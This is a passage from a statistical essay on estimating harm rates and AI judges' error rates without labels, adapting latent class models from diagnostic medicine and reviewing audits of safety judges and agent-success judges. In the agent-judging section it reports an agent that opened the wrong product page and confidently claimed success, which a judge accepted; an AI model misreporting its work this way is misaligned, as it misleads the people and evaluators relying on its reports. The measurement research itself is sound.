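| Dependence between tests 3 and 4 (wrong) | 64.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

All three tools flagged the wrong pair about five times as often as the right one. A likely reason is that the strong agreement between tests 1 and 2 raises their estimated accuracy, so the model's hidden class becomes roughly "what tests 1 and 2 detect". Tests 3 and 4 still agree because both respond to the real disease, and this agreement then looks unexplained. The independence model typically overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by 9 points, and in some scenarios by nearly 40. It also underestimated prevalence. An analyst who followed the plots would often add a covariance between two conditionally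 independent tests and omit the real covariance between tests 1 and 2.

It is better to use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are likely to share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated four- and five-test studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other infections. Models that included the correct pairs of dependent tests did much better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. When they instead included every possible pair, with priors that pull small effects towards zero, the results were reasonable if the dependence was limited to diseased people. With more complex patterns of dependence, the sampler often failed to converge.

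A dependence model can also assume the wrong pattern of correlation. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of allowing correlated errors. In the latent trait model, a single hidden characteristic of each person affects all the tests, much like Dendukuri and Joseph's intensity. The other model allows each pair of tests its own correlation. The independence model did badly for most kinds of dependence, but the latent trait model was sometimes even worse when the correlations differed a lot between pairs. This would be a risk for a panel of AI judges if, for instance, two of them came from the same developer and the others did not.

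## Machine classifiers graded without labels

Medical researchers can seldom check a latent class estimate against the truth. Machine learning has many labeled data sets, so researchers can hide the labels from the latent class model and then use them to check its estimates. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, did this with Hui and Walter's design, using classifiers as the tests.

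Their first data set comes from the 1994 US census and covers 10,771 women and 21,790 men. The task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Slote and Lee trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on different columns of the data. They treated women and men as the two populations and kept 6,513 people for testing.

The second data set describes 569 breast tumours by measurements such as radius and texture. The tumours don't fall into two obvious populations, so latent profile analysis, which groups cases with similar measurements, was used to divide them into two. A random forest and a support vector classifier, again trained on separate columns, then labelled 369 tumours as malignant or benign.

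| Census income | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000, women | 8.4% | 6.6–10.3% | 11.0% |
| Over $50,000, men | about 32% | 29.3–33.8% | 30.5% |
| False-positive rate, logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.0–1.5% | 5.8% |
| False-positive rate, random forest | 1.0% | 0.0–2.0% | 9.4% |
| Miss rate, logistic regression | 39.2% | 35.3–42.8% | 55.4% |
| Miss rate, random forest | 20.7% | 16.5–24.7% | 47.7% |

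| Breast cancer | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, population one | 81.9% | 69.3–94.7% | 63.5% |
| Malignant, population two | 3.5% | 0.0–8.4% | 12.2% |
| False-positive rate, random forest | 4.4% | 0.4–8.1% | 3.1% |
| False-positive rate, support vector classifier | 10.1% | 5.4–15.0% | 13.2% |
| Miss rate, random forest | 31.0% | 19.8–42.5% | 21.1% |
| Miss rate, support vector classifier | 45.3% | 35.7–54.7% | 45.1% |

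Slote and Lee's tables show that their intervals miss some of the true values on both data sets, although they summarise the results as if the intervals contained them all. On the breast-cancer data, all four error rates are inside their intervals and both prevalences are outside. On the census data, the prevalence for men is inside its interval, the one for women is just outside, and all four error rates are far outside.

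### Why the breast-cancer prevalences were wrong

The published counts are enough to find the cause. Population one had 120 malignant tumours out of 189, and population two had 22 out of 180. The random forest flagged only 10 tumours in population two, so it caught at most 10 of the 22 malignant ones. Over both populations it caught 112 malignant tumours and raised 7 false alarms. It therefore missed between 9% and 15% of the malignant tumours in population one and between 55% and 86% of those in population two.

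The estimated miss rate of 31% describes neither population. Its interval contains the average over both, 21%, but not the rate in either one.

The clustering is the likely reason. It grouped tumours by the same kind of measurements that the classifiers use to recognise cancer, so malignant tumours that look malignant tended to go into population one and those that look benign into population two. The latent class model assumes that the classifiers are equally sensitive in both populations, so the small number of flags in population two led to an estimate of about 6 malignant tumours there instead of 22.

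The support vector classifier's false-positive rate also differed between the populations, with a rate of at least 16% in population one and at most 12% in population two. The latent class model counts the extra false positives as disease, which helps explain why its estimate for population one was too high.

### Why the census error rates were wrong

The assumption of constant accuracy also failed on the census data. The random forest wrongly flagged 9.4% of the people who earned less than $50,000 but flagged only 7.4% of all women, so its false-positive rate must have been lower for women than for men.

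The classifiers also shared errors. Slote and Lee's estimates imply that both classifiers flagged about 750 people. If the errors had been independent, the true error rates would have put that number at about 400. The classifiers were trained on separate columns, but their errors were still dependent because the columns are related. A classifier that uses education and one that uses occupation may both label someone with a degree and a senior job a high earner, even if that person earns $45,000.

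The model's hidden class was therefore closer to "looks like a high earner" than to "is a high earner", and both classifiers seemed much better than they were. The prevalence estimates were still close, implying about 1,560 high earners in a test set that had about 1,570. They were close because the lower earners who looked rich roughly balanced the high earners who looked poor, which the method does not guarantee.

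Slote and Lee also tried a version for streaming data, which updates the counts and repeats the clustering as each tumour arrives. Over the last 200 steps, its estimate of one population's prevalence was off by 35 percentage points on average.

### What a split has to do

A developer with one model and one set of prompts might split the outputs into two populations instead of collecting more. The two groups must meet the same conditions as separately collected populations, so the split should use something that affects how common harm is but not how easy it is to recognise.

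Marquetoux and colleagues made a good choice when they divided New Zealand's cattle by island to study *Mycoplasma bovis*. The infection spreads mainly when farmers move animals, and most movements stay within one island, so prevalence can differ between the islands for reasons unrelated to the blood test. Sex seemed a similar choice for the census data, but the classifiers had learned from data in which men earn more, so their error rates may differ between men and women.

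Assuming equal accuracy can also make a study look more precise than it is. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* presents a plan for a trial of a bovine tuberculosis test in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Treating the test as equally accurate in both groups would cut the sample needed from about 80,000 to about 40,000. According to the paper, this gain is spurious if the accuracies differ, and the single accuracy estimate is too high for one group and too low for the other.

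### Splitting at a threshold on a model's score

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, split a data set by a classifier's scores to measure its calibration, which is how well its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among outputs that a calibrated classifier gives a 20% chance of being harmful, 20% are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies.

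Unreliable labels distort this measure. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 outputs a 20% chance of harm and 100 of them are harmful. Judge 1 would flag 80 of the harmful outputs and 45 harmless ones, for a total of 125, or 12.5%. Measured against those flags, the classifier would appear to overstate the risk by 7.5 percentage points, when it actually overstates it by 10.

Hanada and Futami apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to one label at a time. A flag from judge 1 counts as 1.27 and a pass as −0.07, and these values average 10% over the 1,000 outputs. The correction works even if the judges' errors are correlated, as long as we know each judge's error rates and those rates do not vary with the score.

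To estimate those error rates, Hanada and Futami split the examples into two populations at a score threshold. They prove that two judges are then enough under Hui and Walter's conditions. Constant accuracy here means that the judges' error rates do not depend on the score. Each population must also contain both positives and negatives. The score need not be calibrated, but researchers must choose the threshold in advance or on separate data.

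Their proof also gives a measure of how much information the split provides:

(gap 1)² × (gap 2)² × (difference in prevalence)².

This is the determinant of the equations that link the six observed rates to the six unknowns, and the equations have no unique solution when it is zero. It is 324 times smaller when harm rates differ by 1 point than when they differ by 18 points, as they do for models A and B. Harm rates above and below a threshold on a good score can differ by much more than 18 points.

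The scores that best separate harmful from harmless outputs are also likely to separate obvious cases from difficult ones. Hanada and Futami's proof assumes this does not happen, but human labelling does not fit that assumption. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* that human labelling errors depend on the image as well as its true class. They also describe earlier noise models in which examples near a classifier's decision boundary are the easiest to mislabel.

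To see the effect, suppose a classifier scores model B's 1,000 outputs, and the 200 highest-scoring include 160 harmful ones while the other 800 include 40. The judges' overall error rates are the same as before, but both judges recognise blatant harm more easily than subtle harm. Judge 1 catches 87.5% of the harmful outputs in the high-score group and 50% in the low-score group. Judge 2 catches 82.5% and 45%. Harmless outputs with high scores tend to look alarming, so judge 1 wrongly flags 24% of them, compared with 4% of the harmless outputs with low scores. For judge 2, the rates are 19.2% and 3.2%.

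| Quantity | True value | Estimate from the split |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, low-score group | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Harm rate, high-score group | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Harm rate, all outputs | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Sensitivity, judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, judge 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| False-positive rate, judge 1 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| False-positive rate, judge 2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |

In the breast-cancer data, too, the estimated error rates were close to their true averages, and the estimated prevalences were farther apart than the true ones. The estimated overall harm rate is nearly right here because the errors in the two groups' estimates partly cancel. If only the sensitivities differed between the groups, the overall estimate would be 17.0%.

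Splitting on a judge's own score would be worse. If judge 1 flags every output it scores above 0.5 and we split at 0.5, its sensitivity is 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

A score has the advantage of allowing more than two groups. Each additional band of scores adds two spare counts, so a developer with enough data can check whether the bands lie on one line, as with three models. If items with middling scores are harder to judge than items with extreme scores, the middle bands should be off the line.

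### Three judges and one population

A third judge makes it unnecessary to split the data. This approach goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on estimating patients' true answers from recorded ones that contained errors. Their model is now widely used in crowdsourcing, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Its key assumption is that labellers err independently given the true label.

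Three judges give seven free counts for seven unknowns, which are the harm rate π and the judges' six error rates. The seven observed quantities we need are the three flag rates, the three pairwise covariances, and one number that involves all three judges.

To get that number, write each verdict as 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and subtract the judge's flag rate. Multiply the three results for each output and take the average over all outputs. Call this average T. If the judges err independently, their random errors cancel on average, leaving only the variation caused by the true status. A harmful output is 1 − π above the average status and a harmless one is π below it. The average of the cubes of these deviations is

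π(1 − π)³ − (1 − π)π³ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π).

Each judge passes on this variation in proportion to its gap, so

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × G1 × G2 × G3.

The covariance of judges 1 and 2 is π(1 − π) × G1 × G2, as in the tuberculin study, and the other two pairs follow the same formula. Dividing T by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the gaps:

t = T / √(c12 × c13 × c23) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)).

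The harm rate is then

π = ½ × (1 − t / √(t² + 4)),

and the gap of judge 1 is

G1 = √(c12 × c13 / (c23 × π(1 − π))).

We find the other gaps the same way, then use the flag rates to find the false-positive rates. As with two judges, we must also assume that one of them is better than chance.

Suppose judge 3 has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, and all three judges read model A's outputs. The covariances are 0.01044, 0.00985 and 0.00932, and T is 0.00671. These values give t = 6.857 and π = 0.02, the correct harm rate. But the estimate depends on very few outputs, because all three judges would flag only about 8 of the 1,000.

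The method also depends on independence between every pair of judges. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Janes and Pepe, 2007) derived formulas for three tests and concluded that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 share some false alarms, so that both flag about 7 of model A's 980 harmless outputs instead of 2, while judge 3 errs independently. The estimated harm rate rises from 2.0% to 2.9%. Judge 3's estimated sensitivity drops from 0.70 to 0.49, while the estimates for judges 1 and 2 stay at 0.80 and 0.75. This happens because the latent class model treats most of the shared false alarms as harmful outputs that judge 3 missed. It still fits the counts exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error.

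### A third judge or a second population

With 1,000 outputs, adding a third judge requires 1,000 new verdicts. Adding a second population of the same size requires 2,000, as well as the new outputs themselves. The third judge takes less work for a developer evaluating only one model. A developer already comparing several models has the populations, and a score split requires no new verdicts.

Using three judges and one population removes the need to assume that each judge's accuracy is the same in every population and that the harm rates are far apart. But three pairs of judges must now be independent instead of one. If the first two judges are AI models, a third AI model is cheap to run but may share their errors. A person or a very different kind of judge costs more but is more likely to be worth adding.

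A third judge does not solve the problem of difficult cases either. Suppose judge 3, like judges 1 and 2, does worse on model B's subtle outputs and better on its blatant ones. Using all three judges on the unsplit outputs then gives an overall harm rate of 18.6%, close to the 18.8% from two judges and the score split. Varying difficulty makes the judges' accuracy differ between the groups if we split the outputs, and makes their errors correlated if we don't.

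Hanada and Futami compared the options using simulated judges that met all the assumptions. The typical errors in the estimated error rates, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Two judges | Three judges | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups split by score | 2.6 | – | – |
| Ten bands of scores | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No scores | – | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Two judges with scores grouped into ten bands were as accurate as three judges without scores. A fourth judge added little to the banded method, but it gives 15 free counts for nine unknowns, which allows some check on the fit.

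### Calibration with simulated and human errors

Hanada and Futami used the same simulations to test whether corrected labels could improve a classifier's calibration. They trained six kinds of classifier on data about income, credit-card default, mortgage applications and medical spending. They then hid the true labels and simulated two to four judges by flipping them at random, with error rates from 2% to 30%. They adjusted the classifiers' probabilities with temperature scaling, which uses one adjustable number; Platt scaling, which uses two; and fixed bins, which replace the scores in each band with that band's share of positives.

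The table shows the expected calibration error against the true labels, in percentage points, averaged over all settings. Without adjustment, the error was 8.0.

| Adjustment | Fitted to the judges' average label | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| Platt scaling | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Fixed bins | 10.1 | 1.4 |

Adjusting a classifier to agree with unreliable judges made it worse than leaving it alone. Correcting the labels first usually improved it, although temperature scaling with corrected labels still increased the error on the medical-spending data from 10.7 to 12.1. The experiments flipped labels at random, which guarantees that errors are independent and that error rates do not depend on the score, so the results show that the method works when these assumptions hold.

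Hanada and Futami ran a harder test using real human errors from CIFAR-10N, a data set that Wei and colleagues built. It has 50,000 small images of animals and vehicles, and three crowd workers put each image into one of ten classes. About 17% to 18% of the individual labels were wrong.

The workers' errors were not fully independent. If they had been, at least one of the three labels would have been wrong for 44% of images, but the actual figure was 40%, so errors tended to fall on the same images. Differences in difficulty between classes could explain part of this overlap. On about 240 images, all three workers gave the same wrong answer, which no method that uses only their labels could detect.

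Hanada and Futami reduced the ten classes to two, animal and vehicle. This removes many of the workers' mistakes, because they mostly confused one animal with another. The classifier was CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the score was its probability that the image shows an animal. They estimated the error rates with the three-judge model and used the data set's original labels only to check the results.

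| Calibration error, percentage points | Against original labels | Against workers' average label | Estimated from corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed bins, workers' average label | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Fixed bins, corrected labels | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Fitting to the average of the workers' labels doubled the true calibration error, although the error measured against those labels appeared to fall from 2.8 to 0.5. The corrected labels showed the increase, and fitting to them reduced the true error to 0.5. Also using five score bands to estimate the error rates gave almost the same results.

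The correction was therefore robust to some dependence between the workers, but the conditions were favourable. Animals are easy to tell apart from vehicles, and they appear in about 60% of the images, whereas harmful outputs are often rare.

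## Two AI judges scoring the outputs of several models

To apply Hui and Walter's design to AI systems, we replace the two medical tests with two AI judges, which each mark every output harmful or harmless. The populations can be several models that answer the same prompts, or several sets of prompts given to one model. Deciding whether an output is harmful is much harder than telling an animal from a vehicle, and some outputs are harder to judge than others, which matters for this design.

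If the populations are models, giving them the same prompts helps keep each judge's accuracy constant across models, because the models then write about the same topics. But their harmful outputs can still differ in topic, since one model may fail mostly on requests for dangerous instructions and another on requests for misinformation. In the study by Wan and colleagues, misinformation requests made up most of the HarmBench classifier's misses on Llama-3.

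If the populations are prompt sets, one model writes all the outputs, so their style is similar. However, each judge has to recognise all kinds of harm equally well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed less on criteria that need interpretation, especially cultural sensitivity, and that the pattern varied with the category of harm. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because agreement also depends on how common harm is.

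"Harmful" must also mean the same thing in every prompt set. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten "political activities" prompts from a well-known set of requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Complying with one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A judge that counts every compliant answer as harmful would raise many false alarms on these prompts but few on requests for malware.

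### Why hiding the model's name is not enough

A judge that knows which model wrote an output might favour that model. Evaluators can hide the model's name, but the judge still sees the writing. *Know Thy Judge* reports that small changes, such as in an output's style, can shift a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

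The problem would remain even if a judge ignored style and always treated identical outputs the same way. A judge's sensitivity is an average over the harmful outputs that a model produces, and different models produce different kinds of harmful output. Suppose judge 1 catches 90% of blatant harm and 50% of subtle harm, and wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 11% of careful, harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions.

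| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs that are blatant | 25% | 75% |
| Judge 1's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Harmless outputs that are refusals | 20% | 60% |
| Judge 1's false-positive rate | 9% | 5% |

Judge 1 is equally accurate on each kind of output whichever model produced it, but its average accuracy differs between the models because they produce different mixtures of these kinds. If judge 2 is less accurate on subtle harm too, the judges' errors will also be correlated within each model.

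### The bias from borrowed error rates

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee formalize this in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They assume that the judge is blind, meaning that among outputs with the same features and the same true status, it is equally likely to flag an output whichever agent produced it. The features could be the length of a run, the type of task and the number of tool calls. Their judges decide whether an agent succeeded at a task, but the same formula applies to harm.

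Suppose we measure a judge's sensitivity S0 and false-positive rate F0 on a labelled sample, so that its gap there is G0. We then use these rates to correct the judge's flag rate for model a, where its actual rates are Sa and Fa. If model a's harm rate is π, the judge flags a share πSa + (1 − π)Fa of its outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts F0 from this and divides by G0, so its result differs from π by

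bias = [π × (Sa − S0) + (1 − π) × (Fa − F0)] / G0.

For example, we could measure judge 1's error rates on model B and use them to correct its flag rate for model A, whose harm rate is 2%. Judge 1's lower sensitivity on model A changes the estimate by 0.02 × (−0.20) / 0.75, or −0.5 percentage points. Its higher false-positive rate changes the estimate by 0.98 × 0.04 / 0.75, or 5.2 points. We would estimate model A's harm rate at 6.7%. When harm is rare, nearly all the bias comes from differences in the false-positive rate.

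The estimated harm rates put two models in the wrong order when the bias is higher for the safer model by more than the difference in their true rates. If the true rates are 2% and 4%, a false-positive rate two points higher on the safer model is enough to make it look worse.

Ameur and colleagues also express Sa − S0 as the covariance, over the harmful outputs in the labelled sample, between the judge's sensitivity to each kind of output and a frequency ratio. The ratio is how many times more common that kind is among model a's harmful outputs than among the sample's. In our example, it is 1/3 for blatant harm and 3 for subtle harm, and the covariance is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The judge therefore causes no bias if the models produce the same mixture of harmful outputs or if it is equally accurate on every kind.

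Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not always solve the problem. If the repeated verdicts are independent, a majority of five raises judge 1's sensitivity to blatant harm from 90% to 99% but leaves its sensitivity to subtle harm at 50%, so the gap between its average sensitivities on the two models grows from 20 points to about 25.

The formula also applies to a latent class model of two judges and two populations, because the fitted model reproduces each judge's flag rate exactly. S0 and F0 are the common error rates that the latent class model estimates. In the animal-test section, when the sensitivities fell to 0.60 and 0.55 on model B, the estimates for judge 1 were S0 = 0.57 and F0 = 4.3%. With these values, the formula gives a bias of 2.2 points for model A, which explains its estimate of 4.2%.

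In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected a judge's scores using its exact average error rates. The corrected estimates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and did not rank the agents correctly in any of 250 repetitions, whereas using human labels on a random sample of runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

### Accuracy on short and long agent runs

Real judges vary in accuracy with the kind of output. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labelled the runs as successful or unsuccessful, which lets researchers measure the judges' errors. On a subset of runs, a second annotator agreed with 89.3% of the success labels.

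Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of these data that split the runs into thirds by length. Sensitivity here is the share of successful runs that a judge labels successful.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest or cut-off runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER, an earlier judging method | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

On long runs, the judges rejected between half and four-fifths of the successes. When the analysis used a judge's error rates on three agents to correct the fourth, the results were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that it does not show that length causes the drop in accuracy, since long runs may differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, the assumption of constant accuracy fails if accuracy varies with length and some agents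 have longer successful runs than others.

These labels concern success, but there is also some evidence about harm. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that evaluators' accuracy was fairly stable on records shorter than 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless steps, so they would be less sensitive to harm when an agent goes wrong late in a task than when it goes wrong at once.

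Such differences can change a ranking. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Lù and colleagues published for the test tasks from WebArena, one of the five benchmarks they used.

| Agent | Runs | Successes according to experts | Successes according to the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 | 43 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78 | 26 | 41 |
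| Llama 3.3 | 76 | 17 | 21 |

The judge puts Qwen2.5-VL two runs ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put it well behind. The two-run lead could easily be chance, but the judge credited Qwen2.5-VL with 15 extra successes, compared with 4 to 7 for the other agents.

Lù and colleagues describe an error that suggests how this can happen. The Qwen agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. A judge will wrongly score an agent as successful more often if the agent confidently misreports its work than if it reports failure, even if the judge has no information about which agent it is scoring.

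### Two judges, two models and known answers

The data closest to Hui and Walter's design come from Fiedler, who had two AI judges assess two older open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler knew the correct answers, so the table shows the judges' true error rates. Here, correct answers take the place of the harmful class.

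| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers accepted by Mistral Large | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Correct answers accepted by Gemma 4 | 74.6% | 97.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Mistral Large | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma 4 | 56.5% | 44.7% |
| All answers accepted by Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| All answers accepted by Gemma 4 | 66.7% | 78.2% |

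Gemma 3 was right more often than Qwen 2.5, but both judges accepted more of Qwen 2.5's answers. The two-judge calculation ranks the models by these acceptance rates alone, so it would wrongly rank Qwen 2.5 higher however the verdicts overlapped.

The size of the error depends on the overlap, which Fiedler does not report. If the judges' errors were independent, applying the tuberculin formulas to the rates in the table would give estimates that only 34% of Qwen 2.5's answers and 2% of Gemma 3's were correct. The estimated sensitivities would be 120% for Mistral Large and 108% for Gemma 4, so an analyst would at least see that something was wrong. A Bayesian program would keep the sensitivities at or below 100%, so the analyst would have less warning, as in the Bern study.

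Correcting one judge at a time fails too. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 and used them to correct its scores for Gemma 3. The estimated share of correct answers for Gemma 3 was 24% with Mistral Large as the judge and 42% with Gemma 4, far below the true 77%. The bias formula predicts 31% and 49%, so most of the error comes from the judges' accuracy differing between the two models.

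On mathematics questions, the judges' sensitivities differed by only four to six points between the models. But the models' accuracies were also nearly the same, at 73.8% and 73.5%, and the calculation relies on a difference between them.

### An audit of safety judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at harm directly. It tested four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B) on 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. It used plain requests and four automated methods for getting round refusals. The researchers and hired labellers rated the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measure whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

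The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The comparison used 2,746 answers, selected so that half were harmful for each combination of model and prompting method. A judge that guessed would therefore be right 50% of the time.

| Judges and answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |
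| HarmBench classifier, plain requests to Gemma-27B | 58% |
| Average of four judges, all 100 requests | 57% (53% in a figure caption) |
| Average of four judges, the 41 easiest requests | 70% |

When half the answers are harmful, a judge's gap is twice its accuracy minus one. The HarmBench classifier's gap for plain requests was therefore about −0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 on Gemma-27B. Part of this difference may be noise, because each combination has about 140 answers on average, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about four points.

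Accuracy also varied between prompting methods. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the probability that JailJudge gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.50 is chance, so a different cut-off for its scores would not help much. The judges were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers than on the larger models', and their accuracy differed between topics such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation.

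A fifth judge, a version of StrongREJECT, first screened every answer, and people labelled only the answers it flagged. These figures therefore describe the judges' accuracy only on flagged answers. The data omit the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so they cannot give any judge's sensitivity across all harmful answers. The harmless answers in the data are all ones that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged.

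This screening would not change the judges' measured error rates if their errors were independent of StrongREJECT's. Earlier studies found that safety judges agreed closely with people. The judges' poor results here could mean that these prompting methods produce answers that are harder to judge, or that the judges share StrongREJECT's mistakes. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

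The judges tended to fail on the same answers. Three of the four judges each had an accuracy between 17% and 30% on the answers that the other three all got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% on the full data. This doesn't prove that their errors are correlated among answers with the same true status. If all four judges flag most answers, including harmless ones, they will often be wrong together on the harmless ones even if their errors on those answers are independent.

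The paper's abstract gives 6,642 labels, which matches the 2,370 by the researchers plus the 4,272 by hired labellers, but its introduction gives 6,442. The paper also reports that 1,437 answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) harmless, so either the percentages or the counts must be swapped. The percentages are more likely to be wrong, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls as the ratings rise from harmless to harmful. In that case, about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false, similar to the three-quarters of judge 1's flags that were false on model A.

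These false flags affect comparisons between prompting methods. One method generates many answers to each request and counts as a success if a judge flags any of them, so the judge's mistakes also count as successes. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. Outputs selected using a judge's verdicts would make a poor population for a two-judge study, because they contain an unusually large share of harmless outputs that look harmful.

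### When the judges rank the models differently

A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still give a misleading comparison of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a harm rate of 50% and a judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The judge flags 46% of the first model's outputs and 60% of the second's. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

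The judge's gap is 0.60 on both models, so comparing gaps, which Fiedler recommends as a warning check, would not reveal that its error rates differ. If we measured the judge's error rates on the model it flags less and used them to correct the other model's harm rate, we would estimate that rate at 73% instead of 50%. Fiedler does say that equal gaps are not enough to justify using one model's error rates for another.

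Changing the judge can also reverse which model looks worse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested one attack method on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

If the two judges rank the models in opposite orders, that is a reason to check the data, as it was with the two tuberculin tests. A large disagreement between AI judges probably means that they define harm differently or that their accuracy depends on the model being scored, and the latent class model allows for neither.

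Judge errors do not always reverse the ranking of models. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in several languages, had three AI judges mark emails and notes that agents had written, and compared their marks with human labels on 400 items. The judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, and all three produced the same ranking of agents as the human labels. Judging whether an agent wrote the requested email is probably easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

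### Choosing the populations

The populations that come closest to constant accuracy are often the ones with the most similar harm rates.

| Populations | What is alike | What may differ | Difference in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same prompts | Requests | Style, length, kinds of failure | Often large |
| Versions of one model, same prompts | Requests and much of the style | Kinds of failure | Often small |
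| Different topics, one model | Much of the style | Kind of harm, number of borderline cases | Can be large |
| Random halves of one model's outputs | Everything | Nothing, apart from chance | None |

Versions of one model, such as a model before and after safety training, are usually the most defensible choice. But training that lowers the harm rate a lot is also likely to change which harmful outputs remain. Suppose 15% of model B's outputs are blatantly harmful and 5% are subtly harmful, and that training removes nine-tenths of the blatant harm and half of the subtle harm. The harm rate falls from 20% to 4%, and most of the remaining harm is subtle, so Judge 1's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

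If judge 2's sensitivity falls in a similar way, the latent class model will tend to underestimate the safer version's harm rate, as in the animal-test section, and so overstate the benefit of the training. The result of this kind of comparison can also depend on the choice of judge. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for open models, scored the same responses with each of three judges separately. For some models, the patch appeared to improve safety according to one judge and reduce it according to another.

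We could create a difference in harm rates by adding harmless outputs to one population. If these are refusals or answers to everyday questions, they are easier to judge than the harmless outputs already there, so the judges' false-positive rates on that population change too. To add harmless outputs of equal difficulty, we would need to know which difficult outputs are harmless, and we don't have those labels.

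Ameur and colleagues call a judge blind if, among outputs with the same features, its error rates are the same for every model. With blind judges, a better option is to group the outputs by length and topic and do the two-judge calculation within each group, with the models as populations. This works only if the features include everything that affects the judges and the models' harm rates differ within each group. The judges' errors must also be independent of each other within each group, which is doubtful, since the earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench* found that judges' errors were still related among runs of similar length.

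Sorting the outputs into four groups would also leave only about five of Model A's 20 harmful outputs in each. Ameur and colleagues had the same problem when they sorted simulated runs into 48 groups by length, task and tool use. Even with 4,800 labelled runs, only about 80% of the runs they wanted to correct were in groups with at least five successes and five failures.

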